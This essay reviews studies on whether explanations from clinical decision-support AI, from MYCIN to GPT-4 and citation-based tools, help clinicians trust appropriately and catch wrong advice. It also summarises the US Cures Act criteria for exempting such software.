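The result most like Stanford's comes from a survey of physicians who refer patients for scans. They rated transparency significantly higher than other grounds for trusting AI, according to *Referring Physicians Prioritise Transparent AI in Radiology*, a trade journal's summary of the survey. These physicians usually depend on someone else's reading of the image, which may be why they want to know how a program reached its reading.

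Clinicians who can check the output for themselves may care less about explanations. In the interview study *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation of electrocardiograms*, most clinicians did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, provided its accuracy was high. One said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less," because there was already too much to take in. Others said there is no time in an emergency to reason about a computer's output. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn where an algorithm was weak. The majority's view is close to the objection from accuracy, except that these clinicians assumed a guarantee of accuracy that no real tool can offer.

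Interview studies also suggest that how much clinicians want explanations depends on the situation. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, cites two studies in which explanations mattered even more when the program's answer might differ from the clinician's. The Australian critical care experts interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations. Rahman (2026), reporting those interviews, concludes that explanations are critical for establishing trust at first but matter less as clinicians learn from experience how useful a tool is. However, clinicians who stop reading explanations may miss one that would have exposed a mistake.

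Clinicians seem to want an explanation of the particular result more than a description of how the system works. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, found that 14 of its 16 articles on explainability stressed explanations given after the output, while only four discussed how the model worked. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed another set of 16 studies, published between 2020 and 2024. They found that hospital staff mainly used explanations to validate a system's output, and that they wanted information they could act on.

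Clinicians often didn't get the kind of explanation they wanted. Staff found SHAP charts hard to interpret and preferred short summaries and simple plots. One participant in a study of paediatric intensive care described the "mental gymnastics" of working out what a display meant at three in the morning.

Clinicians who validate an output may be testing it or looking for reassurance. In one of the reviewed studies, clinicians' willingness to accept a result depended partly on how closely it matched what they already thought. A clinician who uses explanations for reassurance will get the least from them when the program's output contradicts her own judgment.

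### MYCIN and ONCOCIN in the clinic

Stanford's experience with its own programs suggests that explanation was not enough to get a program used. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the MYCIN project's book, the group had believed that earlier statistical programs failed with physicians largely because they could not explain their advice. MYCIN could explain its advice, and the advice was good, but its builders decided not to introduce it on the wards because they expected physicians to reject it for mundane reasons.

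To consult MYCIN, a physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The researchers also doubted that physicians felt any need for the program, since most seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. Other obstacles included a shortage of funds, the departure of two medical experts, and the group's waning interest in a program whose design they now wanted to improve on. By late 1978 MYCIN was a demonstration system. Within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

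The Stanford group designed their next program, ONCOCIN, to avoid these problems. It advised oncologists on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans, and the Stanford Oncology Clinic began using it in May 1981. The physicians there already filled in a paper form, called a flow sheet, at every visit. ONCOCIN put the same form on a screen, so entering data into the program replaced the paperwork. Data entry took five to seven minutes, and physicians could learn to use the program in half an hour.

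While the physician typed, the program worked out a treatment plan. It then displayed the recommended doses, with a brief justification for whichever dose she pointed to. She could accept the plan or change it. In training sessions, the researchers stressed that the physician made the final decision.

The physicians complained early on that the program interrupted them with questions that were not on the form, and that it required a justification whenever they changed a dose, even if they had only rounded it to suit a different size of pill. Such a requirement can discourage people from overruling a system. The researchers asked their oncologists what range of dose changes was insignificant for each drug, and the program stopped requiring reasons for changes within that range. They also began to study a version that would comment on the physician's own plan and give advice only when she asked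 for it.

One of the most popular additions to ONCOCIN was a printed progress note for each visit. The note had nothing to do with the program's advice, but it saved physicians from dictating their own, which immediately made the program more attractive to use.

Physicians in the survey ranked "little effort to learn or use" ninth out of 15, but MYCIN's builders said they didn't deploy it mainly because of the effort it took to use, and ONCOCIN reached the clinic partly because it saved effort. People answering a questionnaire about an imaginary program may not think about the time it would take to log on.

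The comparison suggests at most that physicians will not read a program's reasons, however good, if consulting it takes half an hour. It can't show that explanation was unnecessary, because both programs offered it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of convenience, because oncologists helped design ONCOCIN, a data manager was on hand whenever it ran, and its users were already following written treatment plans with complicated dose rules. MYCIN's failure was partly hypothetical, since its builders predicted that physicians would reject it and never offered it to them.

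### How intensive care doctors handled unexpected advice

Researchers have since watched clinicians work with AI advice. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, researchers joined six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. They then asked 25 fellows, doctors in the last stage of specialist training, to think aloud over a video call while deciding how to treat four patients with sepsis, taken from real hospital records. Each fellow had to decide on fluids, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

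The fellows had help from a program for three of the patients and none for the fourth. The program searched the records for the 100 patients most similar to the present one. Depending on the display, it showed what those patients' doctors had done, how those patients had fared, what was unusual about the present case, or a recommended plan. No display gave a medical reason why a plan should work.

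When the information surprised them, some fellows tried to explain it themselves. One display indicated that a patient would do best if her doctors stopped both fluids and vasopressors. The fellow remembered that propofol, a sedative often given to patients on ventilators, can lower blood pressure. If the sedative was causing her low blood pressure, her sepsis might be milder than it looked. The fellow decided to give some fluid anyway and to stop treatment if she seemed to be improving.

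Other fellows followed a surprising recommendation once they had thought of a justification for it. Fellows rarely accepted information that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after this kind of rethinking. They often rejected a prediction when they couldn't make sense of it.

This is probably the most important finding for explanation. If a program gives no reasons, clinicians may supply their own, which may have nothing to do with the program's. A doctor can find a justification for bad advice if she is inventive enough, or may reject good advice because its real basis never occurred to her. An explanation from the program would at least give her something specific to check, provided it accurately described how the program reached its advice.

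The fellows challenged the program most usefully when they knew something about the patient that seemed to count against its advice. For a woman with liver disease, the display favoured giving neither fluids nor vasopressors. One fellow objected that the patient might have hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure that liver disease can cause, and would then need a higher blood pressure. The disagreement led the fellow to a possible diagnosis and a clearer argument for vasopressors.

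Other fellows adapted the plan. When the program suggested a second vasopressor for another patient, many agreed that she might eventually need one but wanted to see how she responded to fluids first. An interface that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would not have captured this partial agreement.

Seeing figures on other doctors' choices could make a fellow doubt a plan, even without a medical argument against it. One fellow planned to stop fluids and give diuretics, but looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid after seeing that "pretty much nobody did that" for similar patients. Other fellows were less swayed by the majority, and one suspected that doctors had intervened because they felt they had to do something.

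Mentioning an option without arguing for it also seemed to influence decisions. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display that mentioned diuretics for one patient, 12 considered them and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without the program considered them, though with a group that small, some of the difference could be chance.

The fellows ignored some of the information. A list of the ways a patient was typical had no visible effect on anyone. They also had little use for treatments they considered unrealistic. One asked, "why do I even have to look at C and D?" Staff in both parts of the study saw little point in new advice about decisions that guidelines already settled, such as giving antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis. They were more interested in help with decisions on which doctors differ, such as how much fluid to give. Even then, some wanted to form their own impression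 of the patient before looking at the program's output.

In one case, the program highlighted a patient's history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had shown no current problem. This prompted four of the five fellows who saw it to look for further evidence. They concluded that her heart was sound and felt able to give more fluid. None of the six fellows without the program gave her more than a litre. The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, and nobody knows whether the extra fluid would have helped her.

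### How kidney specialists and obstetricians checked a risk score

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied AICare, a system that gives much more detailed explanations. It estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It plots the risk over successive visits, lists the findings that contributed most, and adds a short commentary written by a language model. Users can click on a finding to see how it has changed.

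The main study had 16 participants at three Chinese hospital sites, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics. They included chief physicians, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five without it. The researchers deliberately included cases the model had got wrong.

Participants challenged AICare when its reasons conflicted with their medical knowledge. A chief physician lost trust in it when it gave great weight to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where she thought this made no sense. A senior nurse doubted that uric acid mattered as much as the system implied. Another chief physician noticed that the commentary flagged a digestive disease when the patient's record showed none. She caught the error because the display let her compare the commentary with the data.

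Clinicians did not always reject AICare's analysis when it differed from their own. One nephrologist usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, but AICare highlighted sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said that this had "opened up my thinking" and that such a discrepancy would prompt her to consult the literature. A resident pointed out that the system could not detect a patient's swelling or a subtle change in mental state, so some disagreements would arise from what a clinician had noticed at the bedside.

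In all these examples, the participants judged the explanation by whether it was medically plausible. This is a sensible way to find a mistake like the digestive disease, but it is less dependable for an unfamiliar pattern, because a learned model's reasons can look odd to a specialist when the model is right or ordinary when it is wrong. Zhu, Sui and colleagues did not report whether the advice in these examples was correct.

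The numerical results are mixed:

| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy (eight participants only) | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |

The rise in accuracy could easily be luck. Eight people assessed five patients in each condition, and they were right 25 times out of 40 without AICare and 29 times with it. Participants did become more confident, which is a little worrying without clear evidence that they also became more accurate.

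Zhu, Sui and colleagues also report that senior clinicians questioned the system more actively than junior ones. In screen recordings, seniors pointed at details of the risk curve about three and a half times as often as juniors and switched between views about four times as often. The researchers call this "adversarial verification" and suggest that juniors used the system as a scaffold for their own analysis.

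This comparison is based on nine seniors and three juniors. The paper defines juniors as people with five years of experience or less, but its numbers add up only if two nurses with 11 to 15 years of experience counted as juniors. The recordings therefore appear to compare nine physicians with two experienced nurses and one resident. Nurses may use such a system differently because predicting a patient's survival is not usually their job. Pointing at a chart may also not indicate critical thought, because several participants found the charts cluttered and some may have been trying to read the numbers.

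Four more obstetric clinicians and students were interviewed after trying the system. One saw it as a second opinion for uncertain cases, and another valued it as a check that nothing had been overlooked in routine ones. These accounts plausibly describe when clinicians want to argue with a program, but four interviews can't establish how often they do.

### Tools already on the wards

The fellows and the AICare participants knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a bad decision. Four studies in the review by Van Dort and colleagues concern tools that hospitals were already using. The tools warned staff about malnutrition, sepsis, delirium and general deterioration, and all showed which findings had contributed most to a score.

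Some dietitians in a US hospital network said that the malnutrition tool had caught patients whom they would not otherwise have seen until the sixth day. But it also gave high scores to patients with a high body mass index, whom they did not expect to be malnourished. One dietitian described reviewing such a patient's chart, finding little cause for suspicion, and concluding that the patient could have waited. She saw this as extra work, but a responsible clinician ought to make that check, because a heavy patient can still be malnourished.

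The malnutrition tool's scores could also be wrong because it ran at fixed times of day, sometimes before staff had entered the key data. A dietitian who saw that a recent weight was missing could discount the score without knowing anything about the model. Even so, one dietitian said, "I wish I knew exactly how it worked".

Physicians who used the sepsis tool had less trouble with this. Six months after its introduction, they generally responded to its alerts and used them in their diagnoses, whether or not they understood the machine learning behind it. Some users of the deterioration tool wanted published, peer-reviewed evidence that the score worked, and one complained that they had received little training in it.

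These accounts come from interviews and focus groups, so they record what staff remembered and chose to mention. They don't show how often a dietitian or physician overruled a tool that was right, or followed one that was wrong. Clinicians can also stop using a tool altogether. A Danish cardiologist recalled that colleagues had stopped using an alarm because it gave so many false positives, which they had discovered only by working with it.

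## What controlled experiments with clinicians show

In an experiment, researchers can use cases with a settled diagnosis, so they know whether a program's advice is right, which may be unknown at the time on a hospital ward. They can also have the program give wrong advice on some cases and show explanations to only some of the clinicians.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate results

Average accuracy can rise even when wrong advice does harm. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 images, first alone and then with a program's advice, and their average accuracy rose from 63% to 65%. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points on images where the advice was right and fell by 7 where it was wrong. Based on those figures, the program would have made the dermatologists less accurate overall if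 more than 30% of its advice had been wrong.

Explanations can also raise people's average accuracy without making them better at spotting a program's mistakes, simply by making them more willing to follow a program that is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is useful here for its method, though it isn't evidence about clinicians in particular. Explanations raised how often participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A combined score for appropriate reliance still rose by 2 to 4 points, and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

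Trust and satisfaction are different outcomes from accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in a program and confidence in their own diagnoses, but the rise in their accuracy was not significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust but could also increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Clinicians' stated trust may also differ from their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians reported scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

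### Heat maps and a biased program

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them nine written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

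The clinicians assessed two cases without a program, and their accuracy on these, the baseline, was 73.0%. They assessed six more with a program's estimates, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see a heat map of the X-ray as well.

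| Advice from | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change in accuracy with heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have made the loss slightly worse or undone more than half of it. Accuracy was a little higher with heat maps for both kinds of model. If the maps had simply made clinicians follow the models' advice more often, one would expect accuracy with the biased models to fall. The result is disappointing for heat maps, but it doesn't show that they increased reliance on bad advice.

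The maps helped little even when they showed the model's fault. For patients over 80, a biased model's maps highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age. To catch the mistake, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, guess that the model was using bone to estimate age, and remember that age alone doesn't establish pneumonia. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence saying that the estimate was high because of the patient's age would have been much easier to challenge, but the experiment did not include one. It ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and tested an older kind of image explanation, so it can't show how clinicians respond to written reasons.

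Neurosurgeons also gained little from highlighted images in an experiment summarised in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a program's prediction, and 88.5% when the program also highlighted parts of the scan. The increase from 87.7% to 88.5% was not significant.

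Other experiments with highlighted images have had better results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites work by Senoner and colleagues, who found that experts shown highlighted images followed accurate predictions more often and overruled wrong ones more often. In other words, *s* rose and *f* fell, as defenders of explanation hope. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* gives weaker evidence of the same effect. Its participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs, and explanations seemed to increase their confidence more when the program was right and reduce it more when the program was wrong, but the margins of error were large.

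### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

Dermatologists distinguish melanomas from harmless moles by established features. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a program that named the feature it had detected and marked where it was. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with the program's diagnosis alone, then again with its explanation added. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase.

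The improvement is less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 scored the same. They all saw the explained version second, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the image. The researchers consider this unlikely because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But dermatologists can improve with practice at the task even if they don't remember the images.

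The accuracy figures aren't split by whether the program was right, so we can't tell from them whether the dermatologists became better at catching its mistakes. There is a small clue in the 753 cases with eye-tracking data, where the dermatologists disagreed with the program 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The program was fairly accurate (86.5% on the test set from which the researchers drew the images), so slightly more agreement would have raised the dermatologists' accuracy even if they had judged its advice no better than before.

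In the same data, dermatologists paid more attention to the screen when they disagreed with the program's diagnosis, whether or not the program explained it. Without explanations, they fixed their eyes on the screen an average of 14.2 times when they agreed and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The eye tracker couldn't show what the dermatologists were thinking.

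This program did better than the one in the trust study, where the gain in accuracy wasn't significant. Chanda and colleagues suggest that its shorter explanations were one reason. The earlier program displayed every feature it detected, including those it was unsure about, while the new one displayed only the feature it was most confident of. A short explanation is easier to use, but leaving out the doubtful features could hide the evidence a dermatologist needs to reject the diagnosis.

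*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises a 2024 experiment in which radiologists improved more with explanations based on features of the particular image than with comparisons to a typical example. They also became more receptive to the program's advice, largely without noticing.

### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

The clearest benefit from written reasons comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model that was already old by the time the paper appeared:

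- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those given a bare diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those given a list. The 7.2-point advantage matters most for explanation, and its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

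However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its diagnosis was right for 80% of the cases when it gave reasons and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, so the radiologists who received reasons got slightly better advice. The reasons still had an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for the correctness of GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations. But when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this test leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference to the advice. Their objection is fair if the aim is to assess step-by-step prompting, but excluding those cases helps to isolate what the reasons themselves did for the radiologists.

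The researchers also reported how often radiologists' final diagnoses matched GPT-4's. Ranges in this table reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

| GPT-4's output | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |

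Radiologists who read step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read almost none. They seem to have gained mainly by following more of the right ones, so *f* may have fallen while *s* hardly moved. This is a useful gain, because rejecting a correct diagnosis is also an error. Spitzer and colleagues say that reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but these figures support that claim only when the comparison is with the list, not with a bare diagnosis. The rates are also only rough guides to *s* and *f*, because they include radiologists who would have reached GPT-4's diagnosis on their own.

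The list did surprisingly badly, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. Durán and Jongsma recommended ranked lists of treatments, where several options may be reasonable, but a list of diagnoses may narrow a physician's thinking. GPT-4 also erred on different cases in each format, and its errors in the list group's cases may have been more tempting.

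Radiologists rated the three kinds of output about equally helpful, despite the differences in accuracy. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A language model can also give the physician sources to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

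Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 171 cases and the physician in 48. Physicians adopted CORA's right answer 64.3% of the time and kept their own right answer 64.6% of the time. In the terms used earlier, *s* (the rate of rejecting wrong advice) was about 0.65 and *f* (the rate of rejecting right advice) was about 0.36, a ratio of 1.8. Since CORA was right in 78% of these disagreements, the ratio would have had to exceed 3.6 for the physicians to do better than by always deferring. The paper's counts imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5% of the time, so physicians who adopted every one would have scored about 5 points higher than they did.

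The citations had a strong influence on what the physicians did:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who thought that a source supported a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. It is hard to blame them, since they are supposed to follow the evidence. But apparent support was only a moderately good sign that CORA was right. In these disagreements, support was missing for 52% of CORA's wrong answers and 29% of its right ones. A physician who adopted CORA's answer whenever a citation seemed to support it, and otherwise kept her own, would have been right in 146 of the 219 cases. The physicians were right in 141, and would have been right in 171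 if they had always deferred to CORA.

These results don't show what effect the citations had, because every physician saw them with every answer. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously, even though Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the two separately. The two groups of wrong answers are also small. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that citations will make independent review easy. A citation can be genuine and relevant without establishing the answer for a particular patient, and physicians in this study often missed the difference.

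### Family doctors, students and the public

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs. They randomly assigned each physician to see a program's prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by a language model. The prediction was wrong for about 2.5 of the 12 photographs on average.

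Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of the photographs. The program's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (about 26 points) and smallest with reasons from a language model (about 18 points), but the difference between these two was not significant.

Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the program's errors by relying on their own expertise, but the data don't really establish this. If physicians are right about one photograph in nine to begin with, they have few right answers to lose, and a physician who swaps her own wrong diagnosis for the program's wrong one is no less accurate than before. A test of whether physicians resisted bad advice would need to count how often they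 adopted the program's wrong diagnosis.

Physicians seem to have used too little of the program's good advice. The program was right about 79% of the time, but with its help they put the right diagnosis first for only about 33% of the photographs. Their top three choices included the right diagnosis about 60% of the time, up from 16.1%, so they often ranked it second or third.

Reasons written by a language model did help physicians judge how certain they should be. The correlation between their confidence and whether they were right rose from 0.08 without the program to 0.49 with the program and its written reasons. This could be useful in practice, since a physician who knows she is unsure can ask a dermatologist.

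The public responded quite differently. In a separate, easier task, 623 people without medical training had to tell melanomas from ordinary moles:

| What they saw | Change when program was right | Change when program was wrong | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with language-model reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

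Written reasons made people follow the program more, whether it was right or wrong. People did better overall with written reasons only because the program was right for 10 of every 12 images. If the same gains and losses applied to a program that was wrong more than about 42% of the time, people would do better with the prediction alone. Reporting only the overall change would have hidden the increased reliance on bad advice.

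Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the program more than the physicians did. This suggests that expertise offers some protection against overreliance. Other evidence on experience is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes research by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. In the melanoma experiment, dermatologists' gains were unrelated to their years of experience.

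The order of events may matter too. Some participants made a diagnosis before seeing the program's prediction, while others saw the prediction first. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. This supports the advice to think a case through before looking at a recommendation, but the measure is crude. The researchers classed someone as deferential if all of their right answers were for photographs that the program also got right. A physician who ignored the program but had only an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would have a 78% chance of missing both of two photographs that the program got wrong, and could easily be classed as deferential too. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

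Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which diagnostic suggestions helped only when physicians saw them before forming their own ideas. Choosing when to show a suggestion may therefore involve a trade-off, since an early suggestion can cause a mistake as well as prevent one.

### How physicians adapted poor advice about sepsis

In most of these experiments, clinicians gave a diagnosis that was either right or wrong. Treatment decisions often have several reasonable answers, and a physician can follow part of a recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, posted in October 2026) examined decisions of this kind. It varied the form of the advice but did not compare advice with and without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations help.

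The researchers used the program from the earlier think-aloud study of intensive care fellows. The program compares a patient with similar past patients. They estimated from the records of 6,928 patients that following its recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the original physicians' treatment. The advantage disappeared for some groups of complicated patients, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems.

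They then gave 228 US critical care physicians between four and six difficult cases each. The physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids, diuretics and vasopressors. Five sepsis experts, who didn't see the program's output, had already rated every plan, and the researchers counted the top-rated plans for each patient as optimal. Each physician worked on one case without the program, and received the same randomly assigned form of advice for the others:

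| Form of advice | Optimal plans chosen | Optimal plans if physicians had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose optimal plans more often than physicians without help, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). They did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did far better than they would have by following the program's recommendation.

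The researchers arranged the treatment plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Without advice, physicians' choices matched the program's recommendation 8.0% of the time. When they saw the recommendation, they chose it 26.8% of the time. This increase was not significantly larger when the recommendation was good, which suggests that some physicians relied on it when they shouldn't have.

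But many physicians moved only part of the way toward the recommendation. A physician might, for example, accept the suggested amount of fluid but change the vasopressors. The share who chose a plan one step away from the recommendation rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise for poor advice was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was.

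Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and think that unexpected advice prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. One participant wrote that the program "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", partly because they felt as if they were being watched. Only seven participants reported rethinking a case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation.

This result is encouraging for physicians who disagree with a program, because it suggests that advice can be useful even when it is wrong. But it may depend heavily on the six cases. When advice was poor, plans next to the recommendation were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. If the best plan was one step from the recommendation, a physician who compromised between the recommendation and her own first plan would often have chosen it. With other patients, the same compromise might have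 produced a plan worse than either.

Showing physicians several options didn't help them adapt the advice. Those who saw options chose one of them more often than unaided physicians would have, but were no more selective when the options were poor. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

### How far the experiments can be compared

The main experiments differ in how often the program was wrong and in whether they isolated the effect of an explanation:

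| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Isolated the explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Half of the advice came from biased models | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma | 76 dermatologists | About 14%, judging by the program's test results | Partly, since plain advice always came first |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | 20–35%, depending on format | Partly, since the format changed the advice |
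| Chanda and colleagues, citations | 46 physicians in dermatology | 12.5% | No |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | About 21% | Yes |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 228 critical care physicians | 68% of single recommendations were not optimal | No |

In all six experiments, clinicians worked from written cases, images or exam questions, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. On a ward, a physician could examine the patient, repeat a test or call a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong recommendation. She would also be interrupted and have other patients to see, and might not read the explanation at all.

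The rate of wrong advice in an experiment affects how clinicians behave as well as the average results. A clinician who meets several obvious errors in half an hour may start to check everything. If a hospital's program is wrong about one patient in 50, she may go weeks without seeing a mistake and stop looking. An experiment with many errors could therefore overestimate how often explanations would help her catch a mistake at work.

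Reviews haven't resolved these differences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the program's competence. One of the 11 varied whether the advice was correct and found better overall performance with explanations. But three of the 11 also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) is more pessimistic about the same literature. It concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily improving their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The meta-analysis that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises found that, on several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with language models did better on average than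 clinicians alone, though results varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial. It compared having a model with not having one, so it can't separate the value of the model's explanations from the value of its answers.

The experiments are also too small to detect a moderate improvement in catching errors. Suppose clinicians reject 50% of a program's wrong advice without an explanation and 60% with one. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 384 disagreements per group in which the program is wrong and the clinician is right. The citation experiment had 48 such disagreements in total, or about one in every 15 decisions. At that rate, each group would have to make almost 6,000 decisions, and more if answers from the same physician tend to be similar. Researchers can reduce the number of decisions needed by including more wrong advice, as Jabbour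 and colleagues did, but then the program is less like one a hospital would install.

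## What the law requires a clinician to be shown

The experiments do not show clearly how often an explanation helps a clinician catch a program's mistake. But US law has relied on clinicians to catch these mistakes since December 2016, when Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but only if the clinician can independently check the basis of its advice. The European Union regulates most such software and also plans to require some transparency.

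### The four criteria in US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. The Cures Act excludes a software function if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
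3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a patient.

Because the criteria concern the software's purpose, a program can meet the fourth criterion even if a physician never opens the page that explains its advice.

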